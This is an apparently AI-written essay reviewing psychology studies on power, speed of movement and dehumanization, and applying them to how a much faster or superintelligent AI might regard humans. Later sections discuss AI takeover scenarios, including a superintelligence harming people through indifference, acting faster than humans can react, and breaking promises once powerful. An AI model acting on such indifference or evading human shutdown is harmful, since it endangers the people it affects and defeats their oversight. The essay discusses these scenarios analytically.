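The two groups also differ in how much harm they can do. A boss who sees an employee only as labor can dismiss him when he is no longer useful. The employee can do her little harm, even if he sees her only as a source of income.

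### Decisions that hurt people

People with power sometimes have to hurt others, and thinking less of those they hurt could make this easier. *Power leads us to dehumanise others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes three studies in which Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel tested this idea. In the first, 102 students read about a fictional poor country called Aurelia. Those with a greater sense of power rated its people as less civilized and more childish.

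In the second study, some students wrote about having power over someone and others about a trip to the supermarket. Those who wrote about power were more likely to support moving Aurelian slum dwellers to an undeveloped part of the country, by force if necessary, and rated Aurelians as less civilized. In the third study, 50 students played a senior surgeon, a junior surgeon or a nurse and chose a treatment for a man with a growth in his abdomen. The more senior their role, the more often they chose the more painful but more effective treatment. Those playing the senior surgeon were more likely to rate the patient as passive and insensitive, traits Haslam associates with machines.

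In the last two studies, the decision accounted statistically for much of the link between power and dehumanization. Lammers and Stapel took this to mean that people dehumanize others to justify hurting them, and suggested that a surgeon who didn't dehumanize a patient might be too upset by his pain to do what is best for him. But the statistics would look similar if students who already thought little of Aurelians found it easier to evict them. Power was also linked to dehumanization in the first study, which involved no decision, and Lammers and Stapel acknowledged that hard decisions were only part of the explanation.

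Another reason for caution is that Stapel's university began investigating him in 2011 for inventing data. Levelt (2013), who chaired the inquiry, found 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and serious evidence of fraud in ten others. According to Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), Lammers wrote on his university page that he had collected or personally overseen the data for all the work reported there. He said he was unsure about one other article, which he did not name and had left off the page. Johnson (2023), in *Methodological and Theoretical Investigations of the Ascent of Human Scale*, notes that the journal had not retracted the dehumanization paper. Stapel's fraud is no reason to assume that this paper's data are false, but independent evidence deserves more weight.

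In two experiments described in ProSocial World's *More power leads to more dehumanization*, Gwinn, Judd and Park randomly gave about 300 students more or less powerful roles, such as the manager in a hiring exercise. According to Johnson, the more powerful students thought their partners had fewer uniquely human traits, both flattering and unflattering, so dislike doesn't explain the result. But in the University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013), Gwinn cautioned that "we don't know whose perception is being affected." Having little power might instead make people see the powerful as more human. A subordinate role also gives someone fewer chances to show ambition, one of the uniquely human traits.

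Johnson looked for the effect in two studies with the ape-to-human drawing and did not find it in either. In one, 146 Canadians wrote about having power, lacking it or what they had done the day before, and then rated fifteen ethnic and religious groups. In the other, 83 people reported how powerful they generally felt. Neither result is much evidence about how people view subordinates, because participants had no power over the Sikhs, Muslims or Koreans they were rating. The first study also used the kind of writing task that had no effect in *Many Labs 3*, and it had fewer participants than the 174 Johnson had calculated he needed to detect a small effect.

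The slaughter experiments with meat eaters, which held up when repeated, are better evidence for the idea that people think less of those they harm. But those experiments concern animals, and people may find it harder to change their view of a person they know.

### When the powerful pay more attention

Fiske's argument assumes that people with power attend to others only when they need something from them. Overbeck and Park reported in 2001 that powerful people attended more to individuals when their role made them responsible for those individuals. In a role-play by e-mail, people in the powerful role were better than those in the powerless role at individuation, which means attending to someone as a particular person rather than as a member of a category. This advantage shrank when the task directed their responsibility toward the organization instead of the people in it.

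If Overbeck and Park are right, the effect of power on attention depends on what the power is for. A teacher and a factory manager may have equal control over the people below them, but the teacher can't do her job without knowing which pupil is struggling, while the manager can meet his targets without knowing anyone's name. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Objects of Power* reports that Gruenfeld and colleagues similarly urged organizations to remind leaders of their responsibilities to subordinates.

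Power is different from status, which is how highly other people regard someone. A wealthy landlord whom everyone despises has power but little status, and a retired judge may have the reverse. In 2016, Blader, Shirako and Chen found that status made people better at taking others' perspectives, while power made them worse. This is probably because people with status can lose it if others change their minds, so they have to keep track of what others think.

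Schaerer and colleagues point out that this research was better designed than most because it compared high power with both low power and a neutral condition. It supports the original claim about power and perspective-taking, but research with almost three thousand people found no effect. The evidence that power reduces perspective-taking is therefore mixed at best.

### If attention were unlimited

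A manager with two hundred employees can't know them all well. This part of Fiske's argument would not apply to a perceiver with unlimited attention, which could study each employee closely without neglecting anything else.

A powerful perceiver with unlimited attention might still have no need to attend to the people under it. For a human boss, that lack of need matters because her attention is limited and she would rather use it on something else. With unlimited attention, even mild curiosity might be enough reason to attend to them. But close attention would not guarantee compassion. In the study by Van Kleef and colleagues, powerful listeners judged a stranger's distress about as accurately as anyone else but were less affected by it. A perceiver with unlimited attention might likewise understand exactly how each person felt without being moved.

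The need to justify harm would remain in full, because a shortage of attention does not cause it. Someone who hurts others and wants to think well of himself has a motive to see them as less sensitive or less deserving, and knowing them in detail gives him more faults to choose from. But this motive requires a conscience. A perceiver that did not mind hurting people would feel no need to justify it, and could harm them while seeing their minds quite accurately.

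## How speed affects who is credited with a mind

A perceiver with unlimited attention might also think much faster than the people it was watching. This could change its view of them even if it had no power over them, because people judge minds partly by speed. In four studies reported in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007), people saw the most mind in things that moved at about human speed. For example, a sunflower turns toward the light too slowly to notice, but in a time-lapse film it can seem to want the sun.

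### From sloths to a purple blob

The researchers first gave 240 people a list of ten or eleven familiar things, drawn from 22 that included wolves, sloths, hummingbirds and rocks. People marked one 115-millimeter line to show how fast each thing moves and another to show how clearly it has a mind. Humans averaged 68 for speed and 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 40 and 32, and rocks 13 and 6. The further something's speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in three samples.

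Rocks and plants would produce much of that correlation even if speed had no influence. Morewedge and colleagues therefore analyzed the seventeen animals separately. People still saw more mind in animals that move at closer to human speed, and brain weight made no difference. But turtles and hummingbirds differ from dogs and horses in many ways besides speed.

To control for this, the researchers showed 63 students nine short films of unfamiliar things, such as a robot hammering a nail and a plastic Godzilla. Each student saw three films at roughly human pace, three slowed to between 0.07 and 0.45 times that speed, and three sped up to between 2.5 and 8 times. They rated how conscious and intelligent each thing seemed, how much it thought about what it was doing, and how intentional its behavior was. Ratings were highest at human pace and lowest in the fast films. But the fast films averaged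 only three seconds, compared with 26 seconds at human pace and 88 in slow motion, so students had little time to notice signs of a mind.

The bias also appeared when students judged other people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, 49 students watched films of three pedestrians on a city street. The first walked at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 meters per second. The middle speed is typical for a city of that size, and students thought pedestrians who walked at about that speed were smarter and more competent, and had more of a mind, than slower or faster ones. This held even when the researchers used only the first film each student saw, so the students were not just comparing one pedestrian with another.

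In the last study, 94 students watched a 35-second cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed. The researchers varied only the speed of the people in the background, who moved at the blob's pace, a third of it or 3.3 times it. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the people around it moved at its pace.

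Because the blob never changed, the result can't be due to how long students watched it or how easily they could follow its movements. It suggests that people judge speed relative to nearby humans, so no speed in itself makes something seem to have a mind. That makes this the most important of the four studies for thinking about a faster mind, but it is also the weakest statistically. The pattern accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and a pattern at least that strong would arise by chance roughly 5% of the time.

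### Why people might read minds at their own pace

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people look for a mind in another being when doing so helps them respond to it. Someone at a picnic benefits from knowing that a dog wants his sandwich, because he still has time to move it. If an animal is too fast to catch or avoid, a simple rule such as "run away" is more useful than wondering what it is thinking. People can easily outmaneuver a very slow creature without reading its intentions. Mind reading is therefore most useful with beings that people can neither ignore nor easily outmaneuver, and these mostly move at about human speed. People can also learn by copying them.

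This explanation fits the results, but none of the four studies tested it directly, because participants never had to catch the blob or get out of its way.

### Whether normal speed just makes a good impression

The students who judged pedestrians rated them only on flattering qualities, such as being smart, so they may simply have had a better opinion of people who walked at normal speed. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a good overall impression raises ratings of particular qualities. Hernandez, Preston (one of the original researchers) and Hepler (2014) tested this possibility in *Timescale Halo*. They reasoned that if people saw more mind in those who walked at normal speed, they should also think them more capable of deceit and irritation.

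They showed films of slow, average and fast walkers to 51 people in a pilot study and 96 students in the main study. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Traits | Slow | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, pilot study | 4.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Bad, pilot study | 4.67 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Good, main study | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Bad, main study | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |

Walkers moving at average speed scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, as a halo effect would predict. In the main study, how positively students felt toward a walker statistically accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22% of the link between unusual speed and good traits.

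Participants in the main study judged how compassionate or scheming each walker was. Those are judgments of character, and a person can seem less scheming without seeming to have less of a mind. The pilot study is more informative here because its participants judged what the walkers were capable of. They rated slow, average and fast walkers almost equally conscious (5.16, 5.24 and 5.22) and about equally able to feel pain (5.06, 4.86 and 4.82), even though walking at an odd speed made people look worse.

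The halo explanation therefore seems to fit judgments of people better than the original one does. It may not apply to robots and blobs, which Hernandez and colleagues did not test. Observers already know that a pedestrian has a mind, but they have to decide whether a blob does, and speed might matter more to that decision.

### Humans in slow motion

Speed also features in arguments about the dangers of AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that because transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, future AI systems could think so fast that humans would look almost still to them, more like plants than animals. In *Import AI 384*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark finds this argument convincing and connects it with *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper by Caltech researchers. They estimate that humans think at about 10 bits per second, although their senses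 take in at least a billion. The researchers expect that people will have to stay off roads designed for much faster machines, just as snails should stay off highways.

Estimates of how much faster than humans AI might think vary enormously. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in the animal advocacy essay *the future will be weirder than that*, imagines AIs that think and act at 100 times human speed or more. A comparison of hardware gives a higher figure of 10,000. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page accompanying a book on AI risk, explains that this figure assumes a transistor would have to change state 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. A transistor that switches a billion times per second could then match a million spikes per second, 10,000 times the roughly 100 that a fast neuron produces. Critch considers a million times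 human speed conceivable.

To find how long an event would seem to a faster mind, we can multiply its real length by the ratio of the two speeds. At 100 times human speed, a sentence that takes two seconds to say would seem to last 2 × 100 = 200 seconds. Dividing a person's walking speed by the same ratio gives how fast they would appear to move. The table uses the average walker's speed of 1.35 meters per second:

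| Speed of thought relative to humans | A two-second sentence would seem to last | A walking person would seem to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1.35 cm per second |
| 10,000 times | 5 hours 33 minutes | 49 cm per hour |
| 1,000,000 times | 23 days | 12 cm per day |

To a mind running at 100 times human speed, a walking person would look slower than a tortoise but would still visibly move. At 10,000 times, the person would seem to move about as fast as the tip of the minute hand on a small wall clock. The person would look like a plant only at a million times human speed, when they would seem to move about 12 centimeters a day, which is slower than some bamboo grows.

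These figures assume that the whole mind speeds up by the same factor. The hardware comparison shows how quickly the parts could switch, but a machine might need far more steps than a brain to complete a thought.

### From slow pedestrians to plants

Critch's argument is mainly about how much a fast mind could do before humans had time to react. It doesn't depend on timescale bias, since a driver can run over a snail without having any opinion about its mind. If AI systems shared the bias of the students in Cambridge, they might also come to see humans as mindless, but the experiments give only weak support for this.

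The experiments covered a much narrower range of speeds. The slowest film ran at 0.07 times human pace, or about fourteen times slower, and the slowest pedestrians walked at roughly a third to half of normal speed. Nobody has tested whether the effect keeps growing at speeds 100 or a million times slower.

The experiments also compared one slow individual with a crowd moving at normal speed, whereas a fast mind would see all humans moving slowly. Before the blob study, Morewedge and colleagues had 32 people rate how much mind the cartoon humans had. The ratings were about the same whether the whole crowd moved at its normal speed or at a third of it. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may credit a slow individual with less mind mainly when others nearby are faster.

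It is also unclear whose pace sets the standard. Observers might compare a target with humans in general, with whoever is nearby or with themselves. If they use themselves, a fast artificial mind would find humans extremely slow. If they use whoever is nearby, its view of humans would depend on whether it spent its time among people or other machines. If it learned what a normal walking pace is from human books and films, humans might look normal to it. Morewedge and colleagues thought a comparison with all humans was unlikely, because the cartoon crowd affected ratings of the blob, but they left the question open.

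*Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis (Zhuzha, 2011), tested whether people see more mind in walkers whose pace is close to their own. Zhuzha asked students to drop a questionnaire in a box down the hall and secretly timed their walk. The students then watched a film of someone walking alone at 1.09, 1.29 or 1.59 meters per second. Among the 64 students she analyzed, those whose pace was closer to the walker's did not see more mind in the walker. But the slow, medium and fast walkers received nearly the same ratings (5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7), so there was no speed bias that the students' own pace could explain. Perhaps ordinary walking speeds are too similar to matter, or perhaps a walker has to stand out from other pedestrians, and the films showed none.

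A fast mind would also have ways around the difference in speed. It could record people and play the recording back faster, as we use time-lapse films to watch plants. It could do something else while it waited for an answer. It could communicate in writing, since a letter that took an hour to write looks the same as one that took a minute.

A mind that had read human books would also know that slow beings can think. Late in his life, the physicist Stephen Hawking could produce only a word or two per minute, roughly a hundred times slower than ordinary speech, and his listeners did not conclude that he had no mind. They knew who he was, and people may underestimate a stranger who speaks slowly. But a mind that had read human books would know a great deal about what humans think and feel, whereas the students in the experiments had only a few seconds or minutes of film to go on.

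Even the functional explanation doesn't imply that a faster mind would ignore humans. People who play chess by mail may wait days for a move, but they still try to work out what their opponent is planning because the next move matters. A fast AI would likewise have reason to study people if they could shut it down or if it needed their help. Thinking faster would not make trucks drive faster or concrete set sooner, so many of its plans would still unfold at roughly human speed.

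The slow-motion argument also involves imagining ourselves watching a frozen crowd. We would soon get bored, but an AI might differ from us in much more than speed. Today's chatbots, for instance, write much faster than people but do no thinking about a conversation between messages, so a user can take a week to reply without keeping the chatbot waiting. A future system that ran continuously could have many conversations at once, or slow itself down to talk to someone. Whether it found humans tedious would depend on how its attention and motivation worked, which we can't infer from how much faster it is than us.

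## Harm from contempt, harm from indifference, and the comparison of humans to ants

A mind that found humans tedious might ignore them, but a low opinion of others can also lead to harm. Kelman thought that most people have an inhibition against killing and that dehumanization weakens it. On this view, dehumanization makes it easier for people to act on a reason they already have to hurt others, but doesn't give them that reason.

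In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, volunteers punished another group's bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks after overhearing the group described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". As Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, such a description probably also makes listeners dislike the group, and the experimenters did not account for dislike. The word "rotten" alone might have led volunteers to choose stronger shocks.

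### Harm for money and harm as punishment

The idea that recognizing a victim's humanity restrains violence also assumes that people see violence as wrong, but many violent people think they are doing right. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish instrumental violence, which is a means to something else, such as money, from moral violence, which the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves. They predicted that dehumanization would make only instrumental violence easier, because a robber does better not to think about his victim's pain, whereas an avenger wants a victim who can feel pain and understand the reason for it.

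The researchers defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to see another person's mind. American volunteers rated, from 1 to 5, how capable various targets were of planning, feeling pain and having emotions. The emotions included hatred as well as love, so that disliking a target would not automatically lower the target's score.

In a survey of 187 people, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (the correlation between perceived mind and approval was −0.39). How much mind people saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their approval of executing murderers or killing soldiers in war (−0.01). These practices differ in many ways, so a second survey, of 101 people, asked only about drone strikes. People who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that killed civilians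 as a side effect (−0.34). How much mind they saw in ISIS terrorists did not reliably predict their support for strikes that killed terrorists (0.11).

Rai and colleagues then asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million for it. Others read that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read only that he was a man, and the rest read that he was John, 29, who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. These are the average ratings of willingness, from 1 to 7:

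| Reason for breaking his thumb | "A man" | "John" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| Punishment | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The details about John protected him from people who wanted the money but not from people who wanted to punish him. This difference is the paper's main claim, but the evidence for it here is weak, because a difference this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the details mattered equally in both cases. The experiment is also closer to a test of individuation than of dehumanization, since calling someone "a man" is much milder than calling him vermin.

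The next experiment tested the reverse, whether planning to hurt someone changes how people see him. Among 352 people, those who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated his mind at 3.91, compared with 4.46 among those who imagined no harm. Those who imagined pricking an evil stranger as a punishment rated his mind slightly higher than those who imagined leaving him alone (3.98 against 3.78), though that difference could be due to chance. This time, harming for money and harming as punishment clearly had different effects. The result for money resembles the experiments in which people saw less mind in animals they were about to eat.

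In the last experiment, the stranger was asleep. Imagining harming him for money no longer affected how much mind people saw in him, but those who imagined punishing him saw more (3.60 against 2.98). This may be because punishing someone who won't notice brings little satisfaction.

These experiments measured opinions and imagined pinpricks, which are very different from massacres. The result also depends on the narrow definition of dehumanization. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) used a broader measure in three studies of how people judge criminals. The measure included whether offenders lacked self-restraint "like an animal". People who felt more anger, disgust or contempt toward the offenders also dehumanized them more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37. People who want to punish someone may therefore see him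 as an animal and still fully expect him to suffer.

### Whether cruelty requires a human victim

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) draws on the philosopher Kate Manne, the psychologist Paul Bloom and Johannes Lang, who has written about violence in the Nazi camps. They argue that cruelty often shows that the perpetrator recognizes the victim as human. People kill rats, but they don't make rats watch other rats die or kill one in public to warn the rest, as they do with human victims. Propagandists also accuse their targets of things only humans can do. A Nazi text of 1939, *The Jewish World Plague*, called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves.

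Over adds that being considered less than human doesn't necessarily put anyone in danger. People give money to protect pandas, and Hitler adored his dogs. Calling a group of people pandas would be strange but not very offensive. "Rat" is an insult because people associate rats with disease and threat. In Over's account, propagandists use such words because just one, like "louse", can suggest that a group is dangerous, dirty and low in status, and that its members are all alike.

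The philosopher David Livingstone Smith agrees that killers recognize their victims as human, but denies that this rules out dehumanization. In his early work, he argued that dehumanizers see their victims as subhuman creatures in human form. He now argues, in *Real Dehumanization* (Smith, 2025), that dehumanizers can't avoid recognizing their victims as human, and so regard them as fully human and fully subhuman at once. Smith's essay *Human Monsters* adds that dehumanizers often start by thinking of people as animals and come to think of them as monsters. This would explain why killers who call people vermin also bother to humiliate them.

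Smith admits in *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, a post for Philosophy Talk, that it is irrational to believe someone is both human and subhuman, but people do hold contradictory beliefs. A more serious problem is that his theory fits almost any behavior, since killers would confirm it whether they treated their victims as people or as pests. Over's explanation, that calling people subhuman is an insult, is simpler because it assumes only one belief. But an insult needs an audience, and some killers say in interviews long afterwards that they did not see their victims as human. They may be telling the truth or looking for an excuse.

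Landry, Ghezae and colleagues surveyed Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, and Indian Hindus and Muslims about groups such as their wartime enemies. They then asked 1,180 people who had rated another group 70 or less out of 100 on the ape-to-human drawing whether they had meant the rating literally or as a metaphor. Overall, 59% said literally, ranging from 42% of the Russians to 67% of the Ukrainians. However, the literal option required only that they believe "in some sense" that the group was less than human. Someone who thought enemy soldiers were morally depraved could easily choose it without having any odd beliefs about biology.

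The same researchers combined 120 earlier samples (128,022 people). Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with blatant dehumanization and at 0.16 with dislike. When they used both to predict support for violence, the standardized effect was 0.30 for dehumanization and 0.04 for dislike. Most of the dislike measures were mild, such as how cold people felt toward a group, which made dislike look less important than it is. In their own surveys, which also included Palestinians, the researchers therefore measured hatred, disgust and beliefs about the group's immorality as well. Dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven survey samples even after they accounted for these attitudes.

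That is better evidence than the earlier studies that relied on one question about warmth, though it still concerns attitudes, not violent acts. It also conflicts less with Rai and colleagues than it seems to. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues suggest the two sides use "dehumanization" for different things. One is openly declaring that people are less than human, which goes with support for war crimes. The other is overlooking their minds, which seems to matter mainly when someone stands to gain from hurting them.

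### Words about minds in Nazi propaganda

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for evidence of harm from indifference in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. They extracted every passage about Jews, 57,011 words in English translation, and used a program to count words for agency, such as "plan", and for experience, such as "hurt". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began killing Jewish civilians indiscriminately. If denying Jews' minds helped make the killing possible, words about their minds should have become rarer before that date.

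Words for experience did become rarer in passages about Jews, but they became more common in other passages from the same propaganda, so the decline was not part of a general change in style. Words for agency showed no reliable trend before July 1941 and then rose sharply. Words such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic" became more common. Landry, Orr and Mere suggest that propagandists first presented Jews as unfeeling and later as scheming demons, perhaps to reassure the many executioners who found the shootings traumatic.

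The evidence for the later change is weak. Agency words increased almost as much in passages that were not about Jews as in passages that were (0.45 against 0.47), so writers may have discussed plans and intentions more during wartime in general. The earlier decline is also uncertain, because only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze, and 81% of the months before July 1941 were missing. The program also doesn't identify who has a feeling, so it would count "hatred" the same way whether a writer meant hatred by Jews or hatred of them.

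If the decline is real, it may have mattered most for people who never killed anyone. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats did less to increase Nazi officials' hatred than to reduce the German public's sympathy. Dehumanization can also come after the killing, as Kelman and Hamilton argued about My Lai. The sociologist Luft makes a similar argument about Rwanda and the Holocaust, according to *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*

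### What contempt and indifference predict

Someone who feels contempt for a person pays attention to him and ranks him low. Someone who is indifferent, in the strictest sense, doesn't think about the person at all. A guard who makes a prisoner crawl is contemptuous, while a shopper who buys a cheap shirt may never think about who sewed it. The two attitudes should lead to harm in different circumstances:

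| | Contempt | Indifference |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely victims** | People who seem to deserve it or who refuse to accept their place | Anyone who is in the way or has something useful |
| **When harm occurs** | After an offense or challenge, even if the harm gains nothing | When harming them is the easiest way to reach another goal |
| **Effect of pleading** | May satisfy the attacker or encourage him | None if nobody hears it, but possibly a lot if someone does |

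Researchers have tested only parts of this. The thumb experiment fits the last row, because a few personal details made people less willing to hurt John for money but no less willing to punish him. Even with those details, average willingness to break his thumb for $2 million was still close to the middle of the scale. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports an experiment in which seeing animals as able to feel was linked to less willingness to harm them for gain, although the overall effect was uncertain.

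People also use "indifference" for a third attitude, in which someone knows that another being suffers and doesn't care enough to stop harming it. Many of the pork eaters described earlier accepted that pigs are clever and ate them anyway. This attitude is worse for the victim than going unnoticed, because the person doing the harm would learn nothing new from the victim's pleading.

### Flooding the anthill

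Several writers have used ants to explain how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, could destroy humanity without hating it. In 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking described someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants. If there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, it is "too bad for the ants." In a 2016 TED talk, the author Sam Harris said that people sometimes take care not to step on ants, but destroy them without a qualm when putting up a building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, simply because it wanted something else more and had a use for the resources that keep them alive.

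This argument is about indifference, so it doesn't require the AI to think badly of humans. It implies that humans would be in most danger when their land, energy or materials were useful to the AI, regardless of how they had behaved.

The comparison often comes up when someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, and someone else replies that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI at AI Impacts, thinks the reply wrongly implies that this is because ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't take by force. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, repairing cracks in places people can't reach, and checking inside walls for smoke or rot. We can't get this work by force, since killing the ants wouldn't get it done.

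She also estimates the cost of hiring them. If an ant eats 2 milligrams a day, a colony of a million eats 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to give the ants a reason to stop foraging for themselves. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor come to 50 grams, so the colony could keep the floor clean for much less than a human cleaner would charge.

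She argues that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants which jobs need doing or what the ants would get in return, and ants may be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. If people could offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would benefit. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. It might have ideas people could never grasp, but people don't need to understand everything about a trading partner to accept a simple offer.

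Grace admits that humans may be worse off than ants in one respect, because ants can do things people can't, while an AI might eventually do everything humans can. The AI would then gain from trade only if human work was worth more to it than the food, land and energy humans use, which it could put to other uses. Grace replies that even a creature with no skills can be worth making a deal with if it can agree to get out of the way. That helps only if the creature has somewhere else to go and moving it takes fewer of the AI's resources than killing it.

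Humans might try to bargain with an AI while it still needed them, asking it to promise them a share of what it later gained. But they would need a way to tell whether the promise was sincere, and they could not make the AI keep it once it became powerful.

Bees are another problem for the hopeful view. People value bees' work but still don't trade with them. Beekeepers breed bees, move their hives, calm them with smoke, and replace their honey with cheaper syrup. If the weaker side is useful, the stronger side has a reason to keep it alive, but not to let it live as it wants. Grace could answer that bees, like ants, can't negotiate. But people who could speak have also been enslaved, so being able to negotiate doesn't guarantee a bargain.

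### Humans who serve ants

Even a powerful mind devoted to a weaker one might fail to help it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans, meaning that humans do what the ants want. He tells the story through the humans' memoirs.

In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because the ants never wanted them to study medicine. In the second case, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of an anteater farm.

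In later memoirs, humans follow rules meant to fix these problems. Some may only give the ants information, but they can't explain what an infection is. Others may only do things the ants would recognize, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug. In the final memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and ends up putting some ants on spaceships travelling close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such cases, since an ant that understood them would no longer be much like an ant.

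These stories assume that humans care a great deal about ants, so neither contempt nor indifference explains what goes wrong. Things go wrong because ants can't describe what would be good for them in a world they don't understand. Conitzer concludes that many current methods of aligning AI suit systems that surpass us by less than we surpass ants, but he doesn't consider the problem hopeless.

### Where the comparison fails

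Humans can say what they want, explain why something hurts and offer something in return. These abilities matter most against an AI that would harm people only because it hadn't thought about them, and less against one that has thought about them and doesn't care. Sweatshop workers can speak, for example, but many people who know about their conditions still buy what they make.

Humans also make AI, whereas ants had no part in making us. Developers can try to give an AI goals that include human welfare, although they may fail. An AI that learned from human writing would also know far more about human suffering than a dam builder knows about ants. If it harmed us through indifference, it would probably know what we felt and give it too little weight, as the pork eaters did, rather than never having considered that we might mind.

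Humans and ants also differ in kind. As far as anyone can tell, an ant can't understand a promise, follow an argument or form a view about how its life should go. Humans can do all of this, though perhaps slowly by an AI's standards. On the threshold view described earlier, these abilities would make humans and a superintelligence moral equals, which ants and humans are not. They would also let humans take part in decisions that someone explained to them. Conitzer is less sure, because some things may be beyond human understanding however patiently an AI explained them. He points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. But people who can't follow the physics of a dam can still understand that it will flood their homes, and object before anyone builds it.

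## What reduces dehumanization

Psychologists have tested several ways of getting people to take other groups more seriously. The oldest is to bring the groups together. According to FORRT's *Intergroup Contact Theory*, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact under the right conditions leads people to see one another as individuals and teammates. He also warned that contact under bad conditions could backfire.

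### Meeting members of the other group

People who have more contact with a group tend to see its members as more human. Contact may cause this, or people who already see the members as fully human may be more willing to meet them.

Brown and colleagues followed people over time to test whether contact reduces infrahumanization or people who infrahumanize less seek more contact. *Intergroup Contact and Outgroup Humanization* (Capozza, Di Bernardo and Falvo, 2017) reports that frequent contact reduced infrahumanization in that study, but lower infrahumanization did not reliably lead to more contact. This suggests that contact comes first. However, Brown and colleagues measured infrahumanization by counting the secondary emotions people assigned to each group, so contact may only have made people like the other group more.

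Capozza and colleagues think the influence runs both ways, and they tested each direction with a small experiment. In the first, 61 Italian students saw Moroccan faces on a screen while words flashed for 40 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Some students got words such as "citizen" and "morality", and the rest got words such as "cub" and "instinct". The students then moved a figure representing themselves toward or away from Moroccan names. Those shown words like "citizen" started moving toward the names faster than away from them (692 against 800 milliseconds). The others showed a smaller difference (708 against 742) that could be due to chance.

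This is weak evidence that humanizing a group makes people seek contact with it. The more direct test was how fast students approached the names, and the human words made no reliable difference to that (692 against 708 milliseconds).

The second experiment reversed the order. Nineteen students moved the figure toward Moroccan faces 72 times while imagining a friendly, cooperative meeting. They then rated Moroccans at 4.74 out of 7 on uniquely human traits such as rationality, compared with 4.06 among students who had moved the figure sideways in response to the same faces. The difference was large (0.91 standard deviations), but the students didn't meet any Moroccans during the experiment, and they gave their ratings right after the task. The comparison group was also not told to imagine a friendly meeting, so imagination may have mattered more than the movements.

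In *Intergroup Contact Reduces Dehumanization and Meta-Dehumanization*, Bruneau, Hameiri and colleagues (2021) studied real contact between groups and blatant dehumanization in sixteen samples from five countries, about 7,700 people in all. In twelve surveys, people who had better contact with a group dehumanized it less and felt less dehumanized by it. Among 1,103 Americans, the quality of their contact with Muslims predicted how much they dehumanized Muslims six months later. Among 487 American students, those who had spent a semester in online contact with Muslim students dehumanized Muslims less.

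The six-month gap makes it less likely that people were just describing their contact to match their current opinion. But an open-minded person might both get on well with Muslims and rate them highly, without one causing the other. The study of online contact was also quasi-experimental. Students were not randomly assigned to take part, so those who did may have differed from the rest beforehand.

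Contact between groups can have lasting effects. *Improving intergroup relations in the internet age* (2015) describes a nine-week online program for Muslim and Christian students, who still showed less bias against each other a year after it ended. Contact also seems to help in tense situations. *Intergroup contact is reliably associated with reduced prejudice* (2023) combined 34 studies and found that contact was associated with less prejudice even among people who felt threatened or discriminated against. But both papers concern bias or prejudice, which can fall without any change in how human a group seems.

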